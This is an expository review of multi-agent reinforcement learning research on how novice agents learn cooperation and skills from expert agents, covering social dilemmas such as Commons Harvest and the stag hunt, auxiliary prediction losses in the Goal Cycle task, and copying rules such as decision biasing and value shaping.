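# Learning to cooperate from expert agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

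## Experts, social norms and trial and error in multi-agent learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, so each can learn from the others' behaviour as well as from its own successes and failures. Some of these agents may be experts, which have already mastered the task or already cooperate with one another. An agent that is still learning is a novice. Researchers in this field study what a novice can learn by watching experts, and how that compares with what it would learn by itself.

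In Commons Harvest, a standard test environment for work on shared resources, agents move around a grid and pick apples, each worth one point to the agent that picks it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a version with seven agents and six patches of apples. A picked apple grows back with a probability proportional to the number of apples left in its patch, and a patch that loses its last apple stays bare. Suppose six of the agents already harvest sustainably, picking where apples are plentiful and avoiding patches with few apples, and the seventh has just arrived. If the newcomer learns by trial and error, it will probably strip a few patches before it connects the bare ground with its own earlier picking, if it ever does. It could instead watch the other six and notice that they avoid sparse patches.

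Watching the experts would save some patches from ruin, but it is less clear whether it would make the newcomer hold back. Picking the last apple in a patch would earn the newcomer one point, the same as any other apple, while the loss of the patch would fall on seven agents. Most experiments on learning from experts avoid this difficulty because they measure skill at tasks such as navigation, where one agent's gain does not harm the others. The orchard also requires skill, but even a perfectly skilled agent might choose not to cooperate. The orchard's experts are therefore defined by following a cooperative rule, not by their skill at picking apples.

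### Learning by oneself in company

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action, given what it observes. After each action the environment returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that have led to more reward. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a default of 0.99 per step, at which an apple a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. Restraint in the orchard means giving up apples now for more apples later, so an agent with a very low discount factor would strip the patches even if it had the place to itself.

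The usual model of several agents in one world is the Markov game. It has a set of states. In each state all the agents act at once, their joint action fixes the probabilities of the next state, and every agent receives a reward of its own. In the partially observable version each agent sees only part of the state, for example a window of grid squares around it. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give agent *i* the goal of maximising

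$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^i_t\right),$$

the expected discounted sum of its own rewards $r^i_t$. Nobody else's reward appears in the formula. Agents that each pursue this goal from their own observations and rewards, treating the others as part of the environment, are independent learners.

Trial and error is slow when rewards are sparse, even for a solitary agent. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and is rewarded only at the goal. Until it completes the whole sequence by luck, it cannot tell which moves were useful. An expert could at least show it an open door, although ordinary reinforcement learners learn surprisingly little from seeing one.

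Other agents make trial-and-error learning even harder. As Leibo and colleagues point out, one agent's learning makes the environment non-stationary for the other, so an action that worked earlier in training may fail later because the partner has changed its policy. Incentives also discourage cooperation when it is beneficial only if several agents cooperate, because an agent that tries it alone gets a bad result and learns to avoid it. In the orchard, a lone agent that holds back gives up apples and still suffers from everyone else's picking.

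Perolat and colleagues followed this process in an early version of the orchard, with independent learners that each used a neural network to estimate the value of every action. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered about, picked the apples they came across, and left plenty to grow back. As they became good at finding apples, the stock collapsed. At the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. Returns recovered from about episode 1,500, mainly because fewer agents were picking at any one time rather than because they showed restraint. The agents had learned to make frequent use of a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. With the beam disabled, the learned policies were much less sustainable. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably.

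Later results make it clearer what hinders cooperation. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained independent learners in an open orchard with either an individual reward for each agent's own apples or a common reward equal to the group's total. The mean return was 67 under individual reward and 420 under common reward, although common reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. The learners could evidently find a sustainable way to harvest by trial and error, with no expert to watch, but individual reward did not give them enough reason to adopt it.

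### Two small games

Two games, each with two players and two moves per player, isolate these incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table below shows the payoffs to the agent choosing the row, and its partner faces the same table.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

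An agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whether its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each gets 1, while each would get 3 if both cooperated. A situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

The stag hunt goes back to a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

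| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is the better choice if the partner hunts stag, hare is better if the partner hunts hare, and both outcomes are stable once reached. This makes the stag hunt a coordination game, a game with several stable outcomes in which each agent does best by matching the others. If an agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p*, while hunting hare guarantees 3, so stag is worth the risk only when *p* exceeds three quarters.

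"Social dilemma" is sometimes used in a narrower sense that excludes the stag hunt, but Leibo and colleagues include it. Their definition requires mutual cooperation to be better for an agent than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Agents must also have at least one motive for defecting, either greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it) or fear (defecting against a defector yields more than being its victim). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives and the stag hunt has only fear. The narrower sense is more useful for learning from experts, because observing cooperation can give a novice a reason to cooperate in the stag hunt but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A novice that has seen nearly everyone hunt stag can expect its next partner to do so, and once it puts that probability above three quarters,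 hunting stag is in its own interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a novice that is certain its partner will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms considers two players who, after each round, play again with probability 0.6. Each chooses between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two trigger players expect a total of 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. When a constant defector meets a trigger player, the defector expects 6.5 and the trigger player 1.5. Each player therefore does best by choosing the same strategy as its partner, as in a stag hunt. A reinforcement learner's discount factor has the same effect as the probability of another round, and with these payoffs, cooperating with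 a trigger player becomes the better choice once that factor exceeds one half. A trigger partner thus demonstrates cooperation and, because it is ready to retaliate, also gives the learner an incentive to cooperate.

In larger groups, agents can free ride, which means taking the benefit of other agents' effort or restraint while contributing none. In Clean Up, another environment that Guo and colleagues tested, apples grow only while a nearby river stays clean, and cleaning it takes at least three cooperating agents. An agent that doesn't clean can still pick the apples. A norm is a rule of behaviour that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow. In the orchard, "leave thin patches alone" would be a norm. The expectation matters as much as the behaviour, because in a stag hunt it gives a hunter the confidence in others that it needs to go after the stag.

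It is unclear which of the two games the orchard resembles. Perolat and colleagues argue from economic theory that in problems of this type an agent typically gains by taking more, whatever the others do, which would make the orchard a prisoner's dilemma. Guo and colleagues measured the payoffs of trained policies in their own orchards and found fear without much greed, meaning that an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. Clean Up did show greed. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of defectors. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on individual reward, which strip patches bare and so reduce their own later harvest too. A defector that took only slightly more than its share might still gain by defecting.

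The orchard also differs from both tables in that no single action counts as cooperating. Leibo and colleagues stress that in games extended over time, cooperativeness is a property of whole policies and comes in degrees. They sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones by some measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam, play the two kinds against each other, and enter the resulting payoffs in a two-by-two table. If the payoffs satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma. A novice therefore first has to learn what cooperating consists of over hundreds of steps, and an example should be most useful for learning this.

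### Four things that go by the name of imitation

In strict imitation learning, a developer collects recordings of what an expert observed and did, then trains the novice's policy to produce the same action for the same observation. Ndousse and colleagues note that someone outside the system must pick the task, find suitable experts and gather the data, and that the resulting agent performs poorly in situations missing from the recordings. A newcomer trained this way would turn away from thin patches because the residents in the recordings did.

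A novice that merely shares an environment with an expert sees the expert from outside, only while the expert is in view, and gets no reward for resembling it. Ndousse and colleagues call learning in this setting social learning, a term that covers any learning from the observed behaviour of other agents, whether or not the learner copies it exactly. In their experiments, which measure skill, novice and expert have separate rewards, and the novice can stop following the expert whenever following does not increase its own reward. This helps when the expert is incompetent, but when the expert is showing restraint in a social dilemma, it also lets the novice learn where the apples are and ignore the restraint.

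An agent can also try to infer the rule behind the behaviour it observes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's actions, and related methods infer the norm that a group appears to follow. A rule is more general than a sequence of movements, so a newcomer that has concluded "nobody here empties a patch" can apply it to a patch it has never seen anyone visit. But the newcomer may still find that breaking the rule brings more reward.

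Finally, in payoff-biased copying, a player occasionally adopts the strategy of whoever in the group is doing best, even if that is a defector collecting 5 from a cooperator who gets 0. Skyrms discusses a model of this kind. The term "social learning" can mislead here. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for processes in which higher-payoff strategies spread, and contrasts it with "self-learning" from one's own experience.

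Who counts as an expert also depends on the learner, as *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) points out. If a newcomer is rewarded only for its own apples, the best agent for it to learn from could be a successful free rider.

### Three tests of stable cooperation

The central question is whether watching an expert teaches a novice only how to cooperate or also gives it a reason to. High scores during training are not enough to answer this. Cooperation can be called stable if it persists after the expert leaves, while the learners keep optimising their own rewards, and when a defector enters.

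A novice has to be tested without the expert, because it can do well alongside one without having learned anything from it. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, studied agents in a game resembling Minecraft and found that when an agent used a crafting table, it had built that table itself less than 10% of the time. The agents benefited from each other's work, but watching experts gave them no measurable benefit. To separate the effect of the experts' work from the effect of watching them, the researchers compared novices that could see the experts throughout, novices that lost sight of them after 50 steps of each episode, and novices that never saw them. The experts stayed active in the world in every case. This comparison tests skill. The effects are harder to separate when testing cooperation, because residents that use a resource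 sustainably keep it growing whatever the newcomer does. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test scenarios, includes one in which a single agent visits two sustainable residents, and describes it as forgiving of the visitor's strategy.

A learner may cooperate only because it has not tried anything else, which is why continued optimisation matters. Geng and colleagues analysed a one-shot social dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner a larger benefit *b*. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but learners that began with optimistic estimates could keep cooperating most of the time if they chose random actions at a rate below 1 − √(*c*/*b*), which is about 29% when the benefit is twice the cost. They explored too little to correct their estimates, and cooperation disappeared when they explored more. A novice that copied an expert and then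 stopped exploring could look cooperative for the same reason.

The outcome can also depend on details of the learning process unrelated to any expert. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The population ended in unconditional defection when all of them learned at the same rate, but settled on a strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection when the rates varied widely. Both populations first went through a phase in which hardly any learners forgave defection, so an experimenter who stopped there could have confused the two.

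An agent that cooperates unconditionally invites exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts an agent as robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner does not cooperate, which makes it a conditional cooperator. *Melting Pot 2.0* also tests this case in a scenario where a visitor joins the two resident agents being tested and uses only the machines that deplete the common supply. The difficulty of the test depends on the environment. In Guo and colleagues' open orchard, a single defector severely cut the other agents' returns by taking the last apples of patch after patch. In a version with two separate rooms, it took more than one defector to do this, because a lone defector that had emptied the first room still had to find its way into the second.

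## Why ordinary reinforcement learners ignore experts, and how prediction changes that

A novice does not learn from an expert merely because the two share an environment. Ndousse and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this problem, circulating an earlier version as *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization* (2020) and publishing it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Later researchers have rebuilt its task in three dimensions, replaced its remedy with others and, in one larger environment, failed to find the effect. The experiment measured only skill. Its experts are agents that already score well, and they do not demonstrate restraint for the sake of others.

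### An open door that teaches nothing

In the key-and-door example, keys are unlimited and the door closes behind each agent that goes through. Suppose a novice happens to see an expert open the door. The novice would rarely have opened it by moving randomly, and now it has seen that the door can open, which is the most useful fact in the environment. Whether the novice learns anything from this depends on how its algorithm updates the policy.

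A policy-gradient method changes the weights θ of the novice's neural network in the direction

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_T.$$

Here $s_t$ is what the novice observes at step *t*, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability its policy gave to that action. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and $R_t$, the discounted reward the novice collects after step *t*, scales that change. If the novice never reaches the goal during the episode, every reward is zero, so every term of the sum is zero, including the term for the step at which the door opened. The expert's actions enter the formula only through their effect on what the novice observes.

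Ndousse and colleagues make a parallel argument for Q-learning, which estimates the total discounted reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After a move to a new state *s′*, the algorithm reduces the squared error

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2.$$

A new network outputs small random values, so at first even an unrewarded move pulls the value of *s* toward the value of *s′*, which links the two states inside the network. But as unrewarded episodes accumulate, all the values approach zero. When the novice then sees the open door (state $\tilde{s}$), the error is $(0 - Q(\tilde{s},a))^2$. A network that outputs zero everywhere already minimises this error without representing how the door came to be open or what lies beyond it.

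The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard policy-gradient algorithm. PPO replaces $R_t$ with an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the network predicted. This doesn't help the novice, because once the network predicts zero and the novice receives zero, the difference is also zero.

The argument applies to a novice that has not yet earned any reward, so it does not prove that reward alone can never teach an agent to watch others. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) gives a stricter result for a narrower case, in which the learner sees the complete state of the environment, stores a separate value for every state, and receives rewards that the expert's behaviour does not affect. Watching the expert then adds nothing, however plentiful the reward, because the state already contains everything that determines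 the reward. An expert can become informative when the novice sees only part of the environment, or when its network does not distinguish between some states. Earlier work by Borsa and colleagues is consistent with this. As Ndousse and colleagues describe it, novices with experts present in partially observed tasks did better than novices learning alone only when the experts visibly used information that the novices lacked.

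### Predicting the next observation

The remedy gives the network a second task, whose error does not depend on reward. From its current observation and its own action, the novice's network must predict its next observation. The auxiliary prediction loss is the average absolute difference between the prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and what the novice then sees:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left|s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}\right|.$$

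In these experiments, each observation is a 27 by 27 pixel colour image of a block of 7 by 7 grid squares. The image passes through several shared layers, including a recurrent memory that carries information from earlier in the episode. The network then splits into one branch that chooses the action, another that estimates future reward, and a third that predicts the next image. Because the branches share their lower layers, training the network to reduce errors in the predicted image also changes the representation the novice uses to choose its actions.

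The open door now affects learning. If the network predicts a closed door and the next image shows an open one, the error produces a nonzero gradient even if the novice earns no reward all episode. Errors in predicting the expert's movements do the same. The next image depends on both agents' actions, and the novice cannot inspect the policy that the expert uses to choose its actions. To predict which square the expert will be in, the network has to encode something about how experts behave, for example that they tend to turn toward goals. It therefore learns a rough model of the expert's policy from images alone, whereas strict imitation learning would need recordings of the expert's own observations and actions.

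Prediction encourages the network to model the expert but does not strictly force it to. An expert takes up only one of 49 squares and is often out of sight, so a network could predict most images well while getting the expert wrong. Ndousse and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for the action of doing nothing, which the novice seldom chose. They also found that the prediction error did not always fall during training, because a novice that discovers a new behaviour also meets new scenes to predict.

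The loss does not change the novice's goal. In the orchard, a newcomer trained this way might predict very accurately that the residents turn away from sparse patches, and use that knowledge to pick the last apples without competition.

The idea also applies without experts. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes auxiliary tasks in general as a source of learning signal when rewards are sparse. How much they help varies. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), researchers trained PPO agents with memory on tasks that required them to keep track of a hidden state, with no other agents present. On one task, the agents learned little about that state from reward alone. When an extra symbol in the observations revealed the state a tenth of the time, agents reached a reward of 0.90 without a prediction loss and 0.93 with one, so most of the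 improvement came from the symbol. The loss helped more when the researchers tested the agents in conditions that differed from training, where it raised the average reward from 0.61 to 0.80, with a wide spread between runs.

### The Goal Cycle task

Ndousse first looked for social learning in easier environments. In *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), a post from the same project, novices in cluttered mazes learned no better alongside two experts than alone. They could find the goal without help, and they were rarely close enough to an expert to see much of what it did. Goal Cycle addresses both problems by penalizing exploration and bringing all the agents to the same few squares.

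The task takes place on a 13 by 13 grid with obstacles and three goal squares, whose positions change every episode. The goals look identical, but agents must visit them in a cyclic order that they cannot see. The first goal an agent reaches always gives a reward of +1. Each later goal gives +1 if it comes next in the order and -1.5 if it does not.

Three goals can be cycled through in only two orders, so an agent that picks its second goal at random has an even chance of being right. Such a guess earns ½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 = −0.25 on average, so a novice that keeps guessing at random does worse than one that stops after its first goal with a return of 1. A competent agent needs only one guess, because even a wrong one reveals the order, and it can then collect rewards for the rest of the episode. But a novice benefits from guessing only after it has learned to remember the outcome and act on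 it, and until then it learns from the penalties to avoid goals.

Agents can judge each other's recent success by colour, which shifts from red toward blue as an agent collects rewards. The software sets the colour from a running score, which it multiplies by 0.99 at every step, increases by any new reward, and resets to zero after a penalty. A reward's contribution halves in about 69 steps, and an episode lasts about 250. Ndousse and colleagues modelled this cue on prestige bias, the tendency of people and other animals to learn from individuals that seem successful. An agent can also see its own colour, so it can check whether its last guess was right.

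Agents that faced the full penalty from the beginning learned to avoid the goals, so the researchers trained the future experts with a small penalty first and raised it in stages. This qualifies the claim that novices acquired skills they could not have discovered alone, because trial and error was enough when someone increased the difficulty gradually.

### Results by seed

The researchers trained five novices in each condition, each from a different random seed, which fixes the network's initial weights and the sequence of layouts. Solo learners had the prediction loss but no experts. All five settled on visiting one goal and stopping, so their return never exceeded 1. Novices that trained with experts but used plain PPO ended up the same way. With both experts and the prediction loss, most novices got higher returns than the experts, and the rest failed to learn the task. Ndousse and colleagues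 left out confidence intervals because the results fell into two separate groups, and the intervals would have described a middling performance that no novice showed.

The sources disagree about how many seeds succeeded with the prediction loss. In the 2021 paper, the caption of the main figure attributes "4 of 5" successful seeds to a different auxiliary loss, in which the network reconstructs its current observation instead of predicting the next one. But the text of the same paper says that most novices with the prediction loss beat the experts, and the caption in the 2020 version attributes the four seeds to that loss. The appendix of the 2021 paper also uses the label for reconstruction when it describes agents that predict the next observation. The 2021 caption is therefore most likely mislabelled, and four of five is probably the right figure for the prediction loss. Plain PPO succeeded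 in none of five runs, so the evidence that the prediction loss helps is suggestive but not overwhelming. If the loss made no difference and four of the ten runs would have succeeded anyway, the chance of all four being in the prediction group would be about 1 in 42.

In Goal Cycle, the key-and-door argument applies only after the first goal, for which the novice always gets +1. A novice that has learned to stop after one goal earns nothing more, so $R_t$ is zero at every later step, which is when the experts are demonstrating the correct order.

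Novices trained with the reconstruction loss also learned from experts, though less well than those trained with the prediction loss. A network has to represent where the expert is to reconstruct the current image, but not where the expert will go next. Some of the prediction loss's benefit may therefore come from making the network represent the expert at all.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. They rebuilt Goal Cycle as a three-dimensional world with uneven ground, at least four goals and a scripted expert, and trained ten seeds per condition with a different learning algorithm. An auxiliary loss trained the network to estimate the expert's current position relative to the novice, using the true position from the simulator, which was needed only during training. When they removed only this loss,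 the novices ignored the expert and scored zero. Agents without an expert also scored zero and avoided the goals, much as the solo learners in the original experiment did. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment for the general claim that an expert's presence isn't enough for novices to learn from it, but it does not show that the network has to predict the expert's next move.

An auxiliary loss isn't always necessary. In the 2020 post, Ndousse made the goals invisible to the novice but not to the experts, and a novice with plain PPO became a reliable follower, though it could not match the experts' returns. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) also did without the extra loss in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, which used a task adapted from Goal Cycle where agents must discover a sequence of goals that does not repeat. In one experiment, each generation trained from scratch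 with PPO alongside the previous generation, which it saw less often as training went on. Later generations did better than a single agent that trained continuously for as long as four generations combined. The grid was smaller (7 by 7) and the agents had a newer kind of memory, so we can't tell which change made the extra loss unnecessary. Ye and colleagues (2025), however, found that experts gave no benefit in their larger environment, with or without the prediction loss.

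### New tasks, and no experts

Ndousse and colleagues tested whether novices that had learned to watch experts could do so elsewhere. They placed agents trained on three goals in unfamiliar environments with new experts, without any further training. The first environment was Goal Cycle with four goals, which has six possible cycles instead of two. Agents trained alone did poorly, and the old three-goal experts did even worse, getting large negative scores by repeatedly visiting goals in the wrong order. The agents trained with experts and the prediction loss followed the new experts and kept scoring well.

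The second environment, Four Rooms, is a 17-by-17 grid whose walls hide a single goal in one of sixteen corners. The reward for reaching the goal starts at 1 and falls to zero by the end of the episode. The three-goal experts did moderately well because their skill in searching for a goal carried over, but the social learners did better by following an expert that knew the new task. The social learners also outperformed the comparison agents in a 19-by-19 maze, even when two randomly moving agents joined the two experts. Ndousse and colleagues report that agents trained by imitation learning failed in the transfer tasks.

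These comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is. In the 2020 version, each average for Four Rooms and four goals includes only the best three of five seeds, which leaves out the runs most likely to have failed. A high score may also reflect a simple ability. In his post, Ndousse had warned that an agent could earn large returns with a rule like "follow a blue agent", which is much easier than working out the order of the goals. He had suggested testing novices alone.

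In that test, reliance on experts developed late. For one successful seed, the researchers tracked performance throughout training in three settings: the usual one, three goals without experts, and four goals with new experts. Early on, the agent did well alone and badly with four goals, which suggests that it was solving the three-goal task mainly by exploring on its own. After about 500,000 episodes, it used expert cues well enough to handle four goals but no longer explored when left alone. Doing nothing was a cautious choice given the penalty, but the agent had lost its earlier ability to solve the task alone.

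To keep the agent from losing its ability to work alone, the researchers changed the mix of training episodes. At about 500,000 episodes, they copied the agent and trained the copy on 75% solo and 25% social episodes. The copy could still solve the three-goal task alone and still used experts in the four-goal task. Alone, it also did better than agents trained only by themselves, all of which had stopped improving at a return of 1, so the skill it first learned with experts remained useful without them. However, the published curves for both the loss of independent skill and the fix come from a single seed, and the researchers did not thoroughly explore other proportions or schedules. Because the agent could still solve the task alone when the mix changed, the result is stronger evidence that the new mix preserves independent skill than that it can restore it.

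### Letting the experts pay

The novices that outscored their experts did so by waiting while the experts tried the goals and took the penalties, then following the order that proved correct. They did not find a better route between the goals. Ndousse and colleagues call this strategy non-cooperative. An expert that makes one random guess per episode has a 50% chance of losing 1.5, so it loses 0.75 on average. A waiting novice avoids that loss but starts later.

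Waiting for experts to discover the order does no harm in Goal Cycle. Every agent has its own reward, agents can pass through each other, and a goal gives the second visitor as much reward as the first. The experts would have explored anyway. But if every agent waited, nobody would discover the order, and each would finish with a reward of 1. Exploration would then resemble cleaning the river in Clean Up, where an agent gives up reward to do work that others can benefit from without contributing. The resemblance is only partial, because a skilled agent earns more by exploring than by leaving the order undiscovered, so someone in a skilled group would still have a reason to go first. However, a group of novices trained only with experts might have lost the ability to explore, as the tracked agent had.

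The penalty gave novices their incentive to watch experts. When Ndousse and colleagues removed it and trained novices alongside experts as before, the novices learned to solve the three-goal task independently, much as the experts had, instead of relying on them. When moved to four goals, they performed about as poorly as the experts did. Trying goals at random now carried no penalty, so novices had little to gain from watching anyone else.

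Social dilemmas often lack such a penalty for the individual. In the orchard, a newcomer loses nothing at the moment it strips a patch. Judging by Goal Cycle, it would have little reason to watch residents who leave sparse patches alone, even if a prediction loss made its network represent their behaviour. The stag hunt is more favourable, because a hunter that goes after the stag alone loses out immediately, and it could avoid that loss by checking what the others are hunting.

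## Ways of copying an expert and what remains when the expert leaves

Late in training, the agent that Ndousse and colleagues tracked in Goal Cycle could follow experts but did nothing when left alone. It is hard to tell from its behaviour what it had retained from them, because nobody specified how its network should use what it saw experts do. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, studied much simpler learners, each with an explicit copying rule.

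Their study and the two larger experiments discussed below, by Bhoopchand and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, measure skill rather than cooperation. The experts in all three know how to collect rewards, but none of the experiments tests whether a novice will give up reward to benefit others.

### Two copying rules

Decision biasing changes the novice's choice of move. The novice has its own policy, $\pi_{\text{own}}$, and a social policy, $\pi_{\text{soc}}$, which always picks the move that brings it closest to where it last saw the expert. A weight ω between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

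$$\pi_{\text{DB}}(a \mid s) = (1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{own}}(a \mid s) + \omega\,\pi_{\text{soc}}(a \mid s).$$

Suppose the novice's own policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to moving up, 0.2 to right, 0.2 to down and 0.1 to left. The expert is to the right, and ω is 0.6. The probability of moving right rises to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.68, and the probability of moving up falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Once the expert leaves, the social policy no longer applies, and the probability of moving right returns to 0.2 unless the novice has learned from the places it reached by following the expert.

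Value shaping changes the novice's estimates instead. As in ordinary Q-learning, the novice stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each location. When it sees the expert take action $a_e$ in location $s_e$, it adds a fixed bonus κ to its own value for that action:

$$Q(s_e, a_e) \leftarrow Q(s_e, a_e) + \kappa.$$

All values start at 1. If κ is 2, seeing the expert move right from a location once raises the value of that move to 3, while the other three moves from that location stay at 1. The novice picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where a higher β makes it favour the best-valued move more strongly. With β at 1, the novice's chance of moving right from that location rises from 0.25 to 0.71. Seeing the expert do it again raises the chance to 0.95. The novice doesn't have to be in the location to learn this, and the bonus remains after the expert has gone,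 until the novice's own experience changes the estimate.

The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes four places where advice can enter a learner: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the single decision. Advice that affects only the decision does not directly change what the learner knows. Decision biasing requires the novice to observe only the expert's position, whereas value shaping requires it to observe both the position and the exact move, which is close to what strict imitation learning requires.

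Value shaping comes from research on people. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, asked volunteers to choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won more often. Between their own choices, the volunteers sometimes saw another player's choice but not its outcome. A computer generated these demonstrations. In this version of the rule, the bonus shrinks as the value approaches that of a win:

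$$Q(d) \leftarrow Q(d) + \alpha_i\,[1 - Q(d)],$$

where *d* is the demonstrated choice and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of imitation. With $\alpha_i$ at 0.3, three demonstrations raise a value from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66, and no number of them can raise it above 1. The bonus that Keßler and colleagues used has no such ceiling. An expert that keeps taking the same route adds κ every time, whatever the route is worth.

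When the demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time, value shaping explained the volunteers' choices better than decision biasing did. The clearest evidence was how long a demonstration's influence lasted. Under decision biasing, a demonstration should affect the volunteer's next choice more than the one after that. Najar and colleagues found that the influence carried over from one private choice to the next in a way that value shaping reproduced but decision biasing did not. When the demonstrator picked the better symbol only 20% of the time, a model with no copying fitted best.

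### Ten episodes with an expert and ten without

Keßler and colleagues tested the rules in a 10-by-10 grid made of four walled quadrants, which the software rotated and rearranged into one of 6,144 layouts. Each quadrant had one reward location. The four locations were worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points, plus random noise, and the agent lost 1 point for every move that didn't earn a positive reward. An episode ended when the agent found a positive reward or had made 40 moves. A novice spent ten episodes with an expert that had practised in the same layout for 120 episodes, and then ten episodes alone. The researchers ran three experiments, each with 1,000 simulations.

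The researchers combined each rule with two kinds of learner. A model-free learner stores values and updates them only from moves it actually makes. A model-based learner also learns where each move leads. After every real move, it uses this knowledge to replay some remembered moves, which spreads information about rewards to other locations. There were six learners in total, including a solo version of each kind for comparison.

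While the expert was present, all four copying learners earned more than the better of the two solo learners, and the two that used value shaping matched the expert. When the expert left, their results diverged, and the model-free learner with decision biasing earned less than a model-free learner that had never seen an expert. According to Keßler and colleagues, it had relied too heavily on the expert and had learned unreliable values for places off the expert's routes. It also had no map from which to work out better values. Its way of following the expert was also cruder, because it measured its distance to the expert as if there were no walls.

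The model-based learner with decision biasing kept improving and eventually overtook both value-shaping learners, whose performance held steady after the expert left, with or without a map. Its early episodes too had been biased toward the expert's routes, but once that influence stopped, it could use its map to replan. An explicit copying rule that affects only the novice's decisions can therefore still leave it with useful knowledge, provided the novice can learn enough from the places it visits.

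The researchers' tuning probably made the collapse worse. They chose the copying learners' settings, including how strongly to follow the expert, to maximise reward over the ten episodes with the expert, but tuned the solo learners on all twenty episodes. The tuning therefore did not penalise copying learners for depending on an expert that would later leave. When the researchers used the same procedure to set the learning rates, it repeatedly produced rates so low that the novices learned little for themselves and did badly alone, so the researchers used the solo learners' rates instead. A model-free learner tuned on all twenty episodes might have followed the expert less and collapsed less. The same problem arises in other settings when developers select agents by how well they perform next to an expert, because this selection does not reward learning to manage without one.

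In the second experiment, two randomly chosen reward locations swapped values when the expert left. Nearly all the learners did worse at first, but the model-based ones recovered. Value shaping was especially vulnerable because its bonuses now favoured routes to rewards that might have shrunk. The average drop understates how misleading an old demonstration can be, because only half of the possible swaps involve the 75-point location. Even so, by the end, every copying learner except the model-free one with decision biasing had more accurate values for the new layout than the solo learners, at least for the locations it had visited.

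The third experiment moved the starting positions by one square. Performance dipped slightly and soon recovered for most copying learners, but it collapsed again for the model-free learner with decision biasing. The model-based copying learners continued to outperform the model-based solo learner. Their internal maps were also closer to the expert's than the solo learner's was, especially near rewards, although neither copying rule involves inferring what the expert knows. A novice that follows an expert visits the same places, so it learns the same facts about the maze. Because the walls never moved, the experiment doesn't show how well such a map would work in a changed maze.

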